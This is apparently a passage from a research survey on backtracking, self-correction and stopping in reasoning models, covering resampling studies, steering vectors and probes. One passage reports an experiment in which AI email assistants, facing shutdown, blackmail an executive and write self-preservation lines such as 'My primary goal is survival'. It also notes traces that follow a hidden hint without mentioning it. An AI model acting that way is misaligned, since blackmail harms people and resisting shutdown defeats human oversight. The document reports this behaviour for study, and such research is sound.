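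According to Chen and colleagues, the language models' traces have the branching lines of expert play, while their choices resemble those of beginners. A fair test of this description would measure people and models in the same way. Researchers could fit van Opheusden and colleagues' full search model to the language models' moves, without using the traces, to estimate how deeply they search. They could also ask people to think aloud and extract search trees from the transcripts. If those trees were also only two plies deep, most of the gap between people and models would disappear.

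### Why a model might ignore its own lookahead

Chen and colleagues suggest several explanations, which could all be partly right. The network may be unable to do the bookkeeping that minimax requires: finding the values of positions scattered over a long trace, keeping track of whose turn it was at each one, and combining the values in the right order. Alternatively, the model may have learned to look for striking threats instead of comparing the ends of branches. In that case, the deeper moves in a trace might describe a threat that the model had already noticed.

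It may also make sense for a model to give less weight to its deeper predictions. With each imagined move, the model can misplace a piece or overlook a reply, and these errors accumulate. In the earlier example, a player should switch from A to B only if the deeper values deserve a weight of more than one third. A model that often makes such errors would do better to keep the weight below one third and play A.

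The Go results make this explanation plausible, because the models there lost track of positions and changed their answers when the board was rotated. If it is right, the models have also learned something about how reliable their own reasoning is. However, a fixed habit of ignoring deep lines would produce the same choices without any such judgement. Researchers could test these explanations by supplying a correct drawing of the board after every imagined move. A model that discounts its lookahead because the positions are unreliable should then give it more weight, while a model that can't combine the values should still ignore it.

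None of this explains why a model writes lines it doesn't use. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the lack of any penalty for doing so. Imagining a sequence of moves takes a person effort, which gives them a reason to stop when it no longer helps. A language model trained only on whether its answer is right isn't penalized for extra text, and GRPO reinforces that text whenever the answer is right. If that is the cause, a length penalty should shorten the deep lines without making the model play worse.

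## Removing, resampling and corrupting steps of a trace

In four-in-a-row, deleting a model's deeper lookahead seldom changed its move. Researchers have also removed sentences from traces, replaced them and inserted mistakes to test whether a written reconsideration, such as a "Wait", affects the answer to a problem. The results can look contradictory because backtracking sentences have large effects in some experiments, while in other data the traces that change direction are less accurate.

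### Comparing answers with and without a sentence

The main method is resampling. In the form that Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) describe in *Thought Anchors*, it works like this:

1. Pick a sentence in a finished trace.
2. Keep the trace up to and including that sentence, and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
3. Cut the trace just before the sentence, and let the model write a new sentence and continue, again 100 times.
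4. Set aside the rollouts from step 3 in which the new sentence means the same as the old one.
5. Compare the final answers.

Suppose a trace for the 3-5-7 puzzle has just given up on 35, and the next sentence is "Wait, try 3 times 7 first." The counts might be:

| | Rollouts | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Sentence resampled | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Resampled, same meaning | 50 | 45 | 5 |
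| Resampled, different meaning | 50 | 15 | 35 |

Resampling appears to lower the success rate by 30 points, but half of the new sentences make the same suggestion in other words. When the suggestion is really missing, success falls by 60 points, give or take about 14. Bogdan and colleagues express such differences as a KL divergence. Here it is

$$0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.9}+0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.1}\approx 1.03$$

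Without step 4 it would be only 0.31. The measure counts any change in the answers, so a sentence that causes an error can score as high as one that corrects an error.

One edited trace is much weaker evidence. If a researcher ran the model once with the sentence and once with a different one, both runs would succeed 27% of the time and both would fail 7% of the time, so the sentence would look irrelevant in about a third of tests. A sentence with no effect can also seem to matter. If the model succeeds half the time with either sentence, the two runs will differ in half of tests.

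### Plans and second thoughts

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. They chose ten competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. GPT-4o labelled every sentence by its function. The sentences with the largest effects stated a plan or expressed uncertainty, and the uncertainty category included backtracking. Calculations and recalled facts had smaller effects. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave similar results.

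An older method interrupts the trace and forces the model to answer at once. By that measure calculations matter most, because the model can't give a result it hasn't worked out yet. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It counts four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. But 6 is 110 in binary, so the leading digit needs only three, and the answer is 19. In sentence 13 the model decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and continuations from that point are correct much more often. Forcing an answer there doesn't show this improvement, because the model has only just begun the conversion.

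The abandoned answer remained useful in this trace. Bogdan and colleagues blocked the network's attention to the sentence that introduces the recheck of 20, and this had an especially large effect on later sentences that note the conflict with 19 and explain it.

Sentences that check earlier work had less effect on the answer than plans did. In one trace about the page numbers of a 488-page book, the model counts 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, so its final difference is 89 instead of 90. It then writes, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence made each of five later checking sentences 25 to 32 percentage points more likely. One of those checks rechecked the hundreds place, which was already right, and the final answer was still wrong.

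These results come from only 20 traces per model. The estimates are also noisy where the model nearly always writes the same sentence again, because few rollouts remain after step 4.

### When a deleted idea comes back

Removing a sentence doesn't necessarily remove the idea it expresses. In the example above, 15 of the 50 rollouts with a different sentence still solved the puzzle, and they must have used 3 × 7 later, since the only solution requires it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address this in *Thought Branches*. Whenever a similar sentence reappears, they resample from that point, and they count the rounds until the idea no longer returns. They then recalculate the original sentence's importance using only rollouts in which nothing similar appears.

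Their main test was a scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. With ordinary resampling, every kind of sentence seemed about equally important. When they excluded rollouts in which the removed sentence's idea returned, sentences that form a plan stood out as more important. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival," disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling and had almost no effect on the decision, with a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003.

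The stricter measure tends to exaggerate importance because it selects rollouts by what the model writes after the change. In the puzzle, the importance of the sentence rises from 1.03 to 2.3 because the 35 rollouts that never return to 3 × 7 all fail, but the puzzle can't be solved without that step. Similarly, a trace that never mentions a plan to threaten the executive will seldom end in a threat, so some of the importance of planning sentences probably comes from this selection. The finding about self-preservation is more reliable, since the effect stayed tiny even under this measure.

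Macar and colleagues also tested insertions. Expressions of doubt that were handwritten or taken from other traces barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Doubts that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A model's own "Wait" may therefore affect its behavior even when an inserted one that doesn't fit its reasoning has little effect. This could partly explain why fixed rules for inserting the word failed in the token replacement experiments. The advantage of the model's own sentences is less clear in mathematics, where a change of plan followed 65% of handwritten sentences and 55% of the model's own.

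Testing one sentence at a time can also miss an influence spread across the whole trace. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions and hinted that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected traces that reached this answer without mentioning the hint, and copied longer and longer parts of them into prompts without the hint. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, usually with no jump at any one sentence. Hinted traces also contained "Wait" 30% less often, so the hint had made the model less inclined to reconsider.

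### Changes of strategy and lower accuracy

Resampling takes a lot of compute, so larger studies mostly compare traces that already contain a change of direction with traces that don't. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined more than a million traces, most of them from Qwen and Llama models that they trained with GRPO. They define a shift as a point where the model switches to a different strategy. A program searched for cue words such as "wait", and GPT-4o then judged whether the strategy had changed.

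They use the term "Aha!" moment only when three conditions hold: earlier versions of the model consistently failed at the problem, those versions seldom shifted on it, and the current version succeeds more often in traces with a shift than in its traces overall. Very few cases met all three. Shifts of any kind occurred in 6.31% of traces. They did not become more common during training, and they did not reliably help at any stage.

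These are the results for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters:

| | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| MATH-500 | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All three | 7.6% | 16.4% | 2.6% |

Shifts look very harmful in the bottom row largely because about 83% of them occurred in Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solved with or without a shift. On crosswords, traces with a shift were more accurate than those without one.

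The same distortion can arise within a single benchmark, because hard problems cause both more backtracking and more errors. Imagine 100 traces on easy problems and 100 on hard ones:

| | With backtracking | Without backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 10 of 10 correct | 81 of 90 correct |
| Hard problems | 18 of 60 correct | 8 of 40 correct |
| Total | 28 of 70 (40%) | 89 of 130 (68%) |

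Within each of the two kinds of problem, traces that contain backtracking have a success rate ten percentage points higher than traces that don't, but when both kinds are combined, their success rate is 28 points lower.

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro checked for this by comparing traces on the same problem. On MATH-500, the gap shrank from 18.4 points to 8.3, so more than half of the original gap was due to which problems prompted shifts. The advantage on crosswords fell from 10.5 points to 3.3, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

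The remaining 8.3 points still don't show that shifting does harm. In the 3-5-7 puzzle, a trace that opens with 3 × 7 can succeed without backtracking, while one that opens with 5 × 7 can succeed only by backtracking. Even if backtracking corrected half of the traces that opened badly, those traces would still be less accurate than the ones that opened well. A fair comparison has to start from the same partial trace, just before the "Wait", as resampling does.

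The smallest model was hardly a strong reasoner, since training raised its accuracy on MATH-500 only from 31% to 35%. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern, with 54% accuracy without a shift and 20% with one. However, the best reasoning models score above 95% on this benchmark, so something in the test conditions may have lowered R1's accuracy.

#### Prompting a second look

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked at the fifth of traces in which the model was most uncertain, measured by the average entropy of its next-token probabilities. On MATH-500, the traces with a shift were still 7.4 points less accurate than those without one, but this difference was not statistically significant when they compared traces on the same problem.

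Prompting the model to reconsider did help. After it had answered, the researchers queried it again with an added cue that began, "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, and the gain was largest where the model had been most uncertain. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right answers wrong. The gain was under half a percentage point on crosswords and negligible on Rush Hour.

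The cue came after a complete attempt and led to another, whereas a spontaneous shift happens partway through an attempt. Repeating the second attempt without the cue would show how much the instruction to reconsider adds. Either way, a model can benefit from going over a problem again even if its spontaneous shifts tend to accompany failure.

### Reflection after the first answer

Many traces continue after reaching an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what follows the first answer in traces from eight reasoning models, with 3,427 rollouts from each model across five mathematics benchmarks. They used a language model to mark every answer proposal, a sentence that states a candidate answer at which the reasoning model could stop. They call everything after the first proposal "reflection".

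The answer stayed the same from one proposal to the next more than 90% of the time. It changed from wrong to right in less than 2% of cases for most models. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures partly reflect how often the first answer is already right, since reflection can't correct a right answer. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at the first proposed answer their detector found, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Letting it continue therefore reduced its error rate by a fifth, from 19.1% to 15.3%. On MATH-500, it reduced the error rate by more than half, from 5.6% to 2.6%. Some of this difference may come from the detector stopping the model too early. Still, that much reflection may be worth the extra computation for a user who needs a right answer.

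Weaker models recovered less often. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on reasoning traces, and these models followed a wrong proposal with a right one only about 4% to 6% of the time. Including more examples of successful correction in the training data did not raise that rate.

Training seems to improve a model's first answer much more than its reflection. Reinforcement learning raised the first-answer accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model by 7.7 points, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1. Accuracy was about 4 points higher after fine-tuning on traces with six answer proposals than on traces with one, and nearly all of that gain came from better first answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer traces expose a model to more ways of solving each problem.

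These results are compatible with the large effects of backtracking that Bogdan and colleagues found, because the two groups mostly studied different parts of a trace. Bogdan and colleagues left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. Kang and colleagues counted only what follows the first proposed answer. If a model drops 35 and turns to 3 × 7 before it has proposed any answer, Kang and colleagues treat the change as part of reaching the first answer.

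Difficulty also affects the two parts differently. Kang and colleagues found more reflection on the easier benchmarks, while on AIME the first proposed answer came later in the trace. A model working on a hard problem may backtrack many times before it has an answer to confirm. Counting "wait" would combine useful changes of plan with repeated checks of an answer that was never in doubt.

### Errors that stay in the text

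Researchers can also insert a wrong step instead of removing one. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes: error propagation, where the final answer is wrong; self-correction, where the model fixes the mistake in the text; and silent bypass, where the model reaches the right answer without fixing the mistake.

Silent bypass is common on easy arithmetic. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the opening of a trace for each problem in GSM8K, ending in an arithmetic mistake, and the reasoning model continued from there. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted opening contains the mistake 3 + 4 = 6. The model's reasoning continues to 10 eggs and $20, then ends. But in its answer, the model writes that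 3 + 4 = 7, so she sells 9 eggs for $18.

On GSM8K, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 corrected the mistake outside the trace in 55% to 78% of cases and within it in fewer than 6%. On MATH-500, they corrected it outside the trace less often, in 41% to 59% of cases. Qwen3-4B, however, corrected 43% of the GSM8K errors in its trace, so not all reasoning models leave out written corrections.

Someone who looked only at the backtracking in the traces would wrongly conclude that these R1 models almost never recover from an error. This is a serious problem for methods that count corrections or extract search trees. However, the models may not have noticed the error. They may have redone the sum when writing the answer, as they would have if the trace had been correct.

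Phan and colleagues tried to rule this out by hiding the question, leaving only the faulty trace. The R1 models still recovered in 41% to 67% of GSM8K cases. But in the egg problem, the trace contains the numbers 3, 4 and 16 and the price, so the model could redo the calculation without the question. A better control would remove the correct numbers and leave only the mistaken total of 6. If the model still flagged that total as wrong, it would have to have detected the error earlier. Memorized published answers are a less likely explanation, since recovery rates were about 70% on newly written problems.

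The models rarely recovered from their own errors. At most 1.9% of unedited traces had wrong reasoning followed by a right answer. Mistakes are less common in these traces, but even among the GSM8K traces with wrong reasoning, the R1 models recovered only about one time in ten. The contrast with inserted errors makes sense if models recover mostly by redoing the work. These models can easily add 3 and 4, so a fresh attempt removes the inserted mistake. A model often makes its own mistakes on steps it can't do reliably, so it may well repeat them when it tries again.

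Phan and colleagues always placed the error at the start, but its position may matter too. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) uses a design that could test this, applying seven kinds of disturbance at fixed points along a model's own trace.

Phan and colleagues nevertheless believe that the models detect the errors internally. They built a steering vector from the difference between the average activations during correct answers that followed faulty traces and during correct answers that followed sound ones. Adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K with inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. On MATH-500 without inserted errors, adding the vector changed accuracy by less than two points in any of the four models.

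Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) studied errors that models make themselves in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A probe on the activations could often distinguish correct traces from wrong ones, even though the models expressed almost as much confidence in the wrong ones. But four attempts to use this signal to correct the errors, including steering, all failed. This is compatible with the result of Phan and colleagues if their vector mainly prompts a model to redo its work, which helps only when the model can get it right the next time.

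## Internal signals that precede backtracking and stopping

A model's activations make the word "Wait" likely before the model writes it. Researchers have tried to find and change the signal responsible, to learn whether it reflects doubt, habit or just the upcoming word. They have also studied the opposite case, in which a model stops checking and gives its answer.

### How steering works

At every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers called activations. A difference-in-means vector is the average of these lists over examples with some property, minus the average over other examples.

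Suppose the list had only two numbers. Just before two backtracks they are (5, 1) and (3, 3), which average (4, 2). At two other places in the trace they are (2, −3) and (0, −1), which average (1, −2). Then

$$v = (4,2)-(1,-2) = (3,4), \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert} = (0.6,\,0.8)$$

To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of this vector to the activations as the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha\hat v$$

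If the activations h are (1, −1) and α is 2.5, steering changes them to (2.5, 1). If the later layers set the log-odds of "Wait" to the first activation minus 3, steering raises the probability of "Wait" from 12% to 38%, and subtracting the same amount from h instead lowers it to 3%.

The second number makes up most of the vector but has no effect on "Wait" here. If backtracks tend to come late, it might only reflect position in the trace. A difference in means includes everything that differs between the two sets of examples, so a successful steering experiment shows that some part of the vector matters without identifying which part. Steering can also push activations beyond their normal range.

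### Steering backtracking and uncertainty

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models worked on 500 tasks in ten categories, and GPT-4o labelled the passages where they backtracked or expressed uncertainty. The vector for each behaviour was the average activation over the labelled passages, including the token just before each one, minus the average over all the traces. The researchers took each vector from a middle or later layer where adding it should have a large effect on the next token.

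On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector made backtracking more common, and subtracting it made backtracking less common. The uncertainty vector had a similar effect on expressions of uncertainty. The two vectors had a moderate positive cosine similarity (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones), but Venhoff and colleagues regard them as separate mechanisms. The overlap could also come from the examples, since a model often expresses doubt just before it changes its approach.

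Because they averaged over the backtracking passages themselves, the vector might contain little more than a preference for words like "wait".

### A direction the base model already has

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tested this with activations from before the backtrack in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The most effective vector came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. They then ran the same traces through the Llama base model and computed a second vector from its activations. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

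Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, and worked about as well as the reasoning model's own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

To check whether the vector simply promoted these words, Ward and colleagues multiplied it by the matrix that turns a model's final activations into scores for each token, a method called the logit lens. The base model's vector, taken from layer 10 of 32, did not noticeably raise the scores for "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but were less effective at causing backtracking. The layer-10 vector therefore seems to encode something that the reasoning model's later layers turn into backtracking.

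The steering worked better than several controls, including vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem. Random noise also made "wait" more common without making the text incoherent, so part of the effect may be a general response to disturbed activations.

These results suggest that the base model already distinguishes some of the passages that come before a backtrack, and that fine-tuning connects this distinction to backtracking. It isn't clear what the distinction is. Ward and colleagues tested whether the vector represents uncertainty, but report in an online post about the work that the result was inconclusive. The vector is active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks when the vector is inactive. They conclude that the vector is only one component of the mechanism.

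#### What reinforcement learning adds

The distilled model learned by imitating R1's traces, so this experiment doesn't directly show what reinforcement learning reuses. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) later compared the two kinds of training in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They let a base model write the text and steered it only where the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token. At those points, they used the reasoning model's activations to choose which of 5 to 15 vectors to add, each for a different kind of reasoning step.

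On three sets of mathematics problems, this steering recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for four distilled models. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, the researchers steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds new ones. The token replacement experiments were consistent with this, since a small share of the trained model's tokens recovered most of the gain.

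"Already has" needs qualification because Venhoff and colleagues trained the vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning model's tokens, and did not simply find them in the base model. A few vectors can evidently bring out the behaviour, but the base model might not organise its reasoning this way without help. The method also recovered only about 20% of the gap for QwQ-32B, which was trained on examples before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 went through both kinds of training too, so the 76% figure may not apply to it.

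The low figure for distilled models seems to conflict with the shared direction that Ward and colleagues found in one of them. Both results could be right if the distilled model uses a feature it had before distillation to trigger a new behaviour.

*Backtracking is Decorative*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a four-part circuit in one model: a sensor, an evaluator that checks whether the reasoning is on course, a gate that combines the two, and a mechanism that produces the word "Wait" or "Actually". The decision to change course came before the word. Reinforcement learning added only the gate; the base model already had the other three parts.

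Removing the signal that drives backtracking roughly halved it in several model families without changing accuracy, so many backtracks were unnecessary on the problems tested. The paper's title goes further than this result supports, because the remaining backtracks may have included the useful ones, and a model may also correct itself without announcing it.

Adding more of these words can lower accuracy. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) broke down the activations of the same distilled Llama model into 32,768 features and estimated how much each contributed to the probability of "wait". They then steered four of the features during the first 100 tokens of responses to 100 MATH-500 problems. Steering a feature that promotes "wait" lowered accuracy from 81% to 61%, while steering three that suppress it left accuracy between 79%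 and 84%. Responses became longer with all four.

Some of the suppressing features were active where the model finished its reasoning or stated its final answer. Steering with several features made the model finish, and steering in the opposite direction made it continue. The signals for backtracking and stopping therefore overlap, at least in this model.

### Predicting a backtrack

If an internal signal precedes the word that marks a backtrack, a probe should be able to predict the backtrack. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, tests this on traces divided into chunks. Between 3% and 10% of the chunks contained backtracking, and these chunks tended to cluster.

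*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) also found bursts of backtracking in 6,000 Qwen3-8B traces on AIME problems. Traces with an early, isolated correction often still reached the right answer, while traces with wrong answers had more bursts that began late in the reasoning. Harder problems could explain both the errors and the late bursts.

The workshop study compared probes with predictors based on surface features of the text. The surface-feature predictors reached a ROC-AUC of up to 0.80, meaning that the best one scored a randomly chosen chunk with backtracking higher than a randomly chosen chunk without it 80% of the time. Guessing would give a ROC-AUC of 0.50.

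A predictor of rare events can have a high ROC-AUC and still raise many false alarms, so the study also reports the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate. This is the share of backtracks a predictor catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 5% of the chunks without backtracking. The best probe caught 47%. If 50 of 1,000 chunks contained backtracking, it would catch about 24 of them and raise about 48 false alarms, so two out of three alarms would be false.

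Probes outperformed surface features both at detecting a backtrack in progress and at predicting one in the next step. Backtracks cluster, which makes both tasks easier because a recent backtrack makes another more likely. But a model computes its activations from the text so far, so a more capable reader of that text might predict backtracks as well as the probes do.

### The same answer, several times

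*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of stopping. It covers three 32-billion-parameter models on three mathematics benchmarks (AIME 2026, GSM8K and OMEGA-500) and two multiple-choice benchmarks (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro). A language model marked the answer proposals in each trace.

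| | Rollouts with one distinct answer | Proposals in those rollouts | Proposals in rollouts with two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 84.4% | 8.6 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.3% | 6.0 | 11.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.6% | 4.7 | 11.2 |

In most rollouts, the model states the same answer about five to nine times and never proposes another. Even on GSM8K's school arithmetic, Olmo's single-answer rollouts averaged 8.6 proposals. The counts include some immediate restatements, such as "So the answer is 10. Therefore, I believe the answer is 10", so not every proposal follows a new check. However, a word such as "Wait" or "But" came right after 52% to 62% of the proposals before the last, but after at most 2% of the final ones.

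Kang and colleagues had also found that reflection after the first answer seldom changes it. The last answer a model proposes is usually the same as the one before, so what differs inside the model at that point?

### Confidence and commitment

Cheng and colleagues computed two vectors. For the confidence vector, they interrupted the trace after each proposal, had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and compared activations for high and low ratings. For the commitment vector, they compared final proposals with earlier ones.

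They then steered the model at a single token and measured how this changed the probability of a backtracking word and the model's stated confidence. In each cell below, the first number is the effect of subtracting the vector and the second is the effect of adding it.

| | Backtracking, confidence vector | Backtracking, commitment vector | Stated confidence, confidence vector | Stated confidence, commitment vector |
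|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | +36, −22 points | +26, −30 points | −3.5, +1.2 | −0.5, +0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | +42, −22 points | +40, −24 points | −3.3, +1.0 | −0.6, +0.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +40, −34 points | +43, −38 points | −5.2, +0.9 | −0.3, +0.3 |

The confidence vector controlled backtracking about as well as the commitment vector did, although it was derived from confidence ratings. The commitment vector had little effect on stated confidence. Both vectors raised confidence only slightly, partly because many ratings were already close to 9.

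This asymmetry makes sense if confidence is one of the causes of stopping. Changing the model's confidence should then change when it stops, but directly pushing it to stop or continue need not change its confidence. The logit lens supports this reading. Olmo's confidence vector promotes words such as "flawless" in one direction and "questionable" in the other, while its commitment vector promotes the start of the marker that ends the reasoning. The two vectors are also nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03.

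The confidence vector kept 89% of its effect on backtracking when Cheng and colleagues matched the high- and low-confidence examples by position in the trace. Without this matching, the vector might just have separated late proposals from early ones, because confidence tends to rise during a trace.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a similar link using a very different method. They took conversations about a game in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, and built a vector by comparing activations after a paragraph meets the rule with those before. When Qwen3-8B worked on AIME problems, its activations along this vector dropped sharply just before it backtracked. Adding the vector raised stated confidence and reduced backtracking. Because two such different methods agree, the result is less likely to depend on the wording of the confidence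 question.

#### Shorter traces at a small cost

Cheng and colleagues next steered the model continuously as it wrote on from an answer proposal. When they added the confidence vector at proposals before the last, the rest of the response was on average 1,323 tokens shorter and contained 4.2 fewer proposals. When they subtracted it, the rest was 2,511 tokens longer and contained 4.8 more proposals. Overall accuracy changed by at most 1.2 percentage points in any model at the strengths they chose, but stronger steering sometimes produced degenerate text.

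Some of the removed checks were useful. On problems that the model had answered correctly in at least one rollout, 16% to 17% of continuations from wrong proposals ended in the right answer without steering. Adding confidence lowered this to between 11% and 15%. It also made two of the models slightly less likely to abandon a right answer, so the total effect on accuracy was small.

They also tried weaker steering from the beginning of the response or after 5,000 tokens:

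| Change with added confidence | Length, from the start | Accuracy, from the start | Length, after 5,000 tokens | Accuracy, after 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −15.2% | −2.3 points | −7.1% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen3 32B | −8.4% | −0.4 points | −3.0% | +0.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −20.0% | −1.2 points | −10.4% | −0.7 points |

Only Olmo's loss of 2.3 points is clearly distinguishable from chance. The pattern suggests that doubt is more valuable while the model is still choosing an approach than after it has an answer. This agrees with the large effects that Bogdan and colleagues found for plans and expressions of uncertainty before the answer was settled.

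### Does the model stop at a confidence threshold?

Cheng and colleagues first hypothesized that a model grows more confident as it checks its work and stops once it is confident enough. In the simplest version, a single threshold applies everywhere. The model's confidence would be below that threshold at every proposal where it continues and above it at every final proposal.

The data don't fit this version. The Spearman (rank) correlation between stated confidence and whether a proposal was final was 0.15. Even perfect separation would give only about 0.59, because most proposals are not final. Comparing proposals within the same trace, which allows for a different threshold in each trace, raises the correlation only to 0.22, out of a possible 0.57. For traces with wrong answers, the correlation across all proposals was 0.01.

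Stated confidence might be a poor measure of the internal signal. On a smaller set of proposals, half of them final, the strength of the activations along the confidence vector had a correlation with stopping of 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen3, where the maximum possible was 0.87. These correlations are stronger than those for stated confidence, but still too weak for a threshold to reliably separate final proposals from the others. In the distilled model the correlation was zero, even though steering with the vector worked well. Adding a vector can therefore control when a model stops even if that vector isn't what normally determines it.

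Olmo and Qwen3 were trained with reinforcement learning and the distilled model was not, so Cheng and colleagues suggest measuring whether such training strengthens the link. Comparing these three models can't settle the question because they also differ in other ways.

Confidence is also not always necessary for stopping. Some traces end in resignation, with the model remarking that it has spent a long time on the problem and will go with its current answer. Repeating an answer also seems to make stopping more likely. The researchers took proposals that the model was about to follow with a backtrack and inserted the neutral sentence "So the answer is X" after them. This raised the share of traces that ended within 128 tokens by 6, 18 and 24 percentage points in the three models. Confident sentences raised it by 16, 27 and 44 points. Restating an answer may increase the model's confidence,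 or the model may have learned that two proposals in a row usually come at the end of a trace.

It might be better to describe the model as having some chance of stopping at each proposal, which rises with confidence, repetition and perhaps the length of the trace so far. Even a fixed chance would explain some of the data. A model with a one-in-six chance of stopping at each proposal would average six proposals per trace, with a standard deviation of 5.5. Qwen3's single-answer traces average 6.0 with a standard deviation of 4.9, though this figure combines five very different benchmarks. The steering results show that the chance is not fixed, which the counts alone would not show.

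Training may have given the model little reason to learn a sharper stopping rule, since a reward for right answers alone doesn't penalise extra checks. In the experiments that steered from a proposal, adding confidence lowered accuracy by roughly half a percentage point for every 1,000 tokens saved. The accuracy differences are too small for a precise estimate, but even a small penalty on length could favour earlier stopping. If a model trained with such a penalty used confidence to decide which checks to skip, confidence should correlate more strongly with stopping.

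### Revision without written text

All these models write out their reasoning, so an internal signal could depend on what they have already written. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) looked for revision in Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons without text. Huginn passes its activations through the same four layers many times before it produces a token. It was trained with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can read off the answer it would give after each one.

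Cui and Ye gave Huginn 260 four-option multiple-choice questions and ran 30 passes, repeating each question with the options in 25 different orders. One question states that starfish are not fish and asks what they are. Huginn first favoured "fish", then switched to "echinoderm".

Huginn was counted as backtracking if one option led for at least three passes in a row and a different option, which became the final answer, later led for at least three in a row. It backtracked in 32% of cases, and its accuracy was 34% higher when it did. In 72% of backtracks, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and in 52% the new answer was right. Huginn's answers took 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

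The new answer is also the final one, so Huginn's accuracy was about 52% in the cases with backtracking. A relative gain of 34% would put its accuracy in the other cases at around 39%. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Cui and Ye conclude that Huginn is more accurate because it revises, but they did not test whether accuracy falls when revisions are prevented.

They also divide the abandoned answers among the three wrong options, and the shares add up to 100%. This seems to leave out cases where Huginn switched from a right answer to a wrong one, which would make backtracking look more useful than it is. With only wrong options counted, the chance of picking the closest one at random is 33%, not the 25% they use for comparison, though the observed 72% is well above both.

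The leading answer can change without a search. Early passes might reflect word associations, such as "starfish" with "fish", and later passes might gradually compute a better answer without comparing alternatives. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) studied the same model on arithmetic and found little evidence of hidden step-by-step reasoning. The apparent content of the model's activations depended strongly on the decoding method, and more passes improved its accuracy on GSM8K only slightly. Huginn can change its answer without writing anything down, but it is much less clear that it can work through a problem that way.

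## When a model can tell that its reasoning is going wrong

Suppose a model working on the 3-5-7 puzzle has just written 5 × 7 = 35, which can't lead to 26. Saying that the model "can tell" could mean four things. A researcher may be able to predict the failure from the model's activations with a probe. The model may be able to report it, for example by giving a low rating when asked how confident it is. The model may leave the branch because of this information. And leaving the branch for that reason may help it reach 26 more often.

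A probe may find information about an error that the rest of the network does not use, and a model that backtracks for a good reason may still repeat its mistake.

### Probes on intermediate answers

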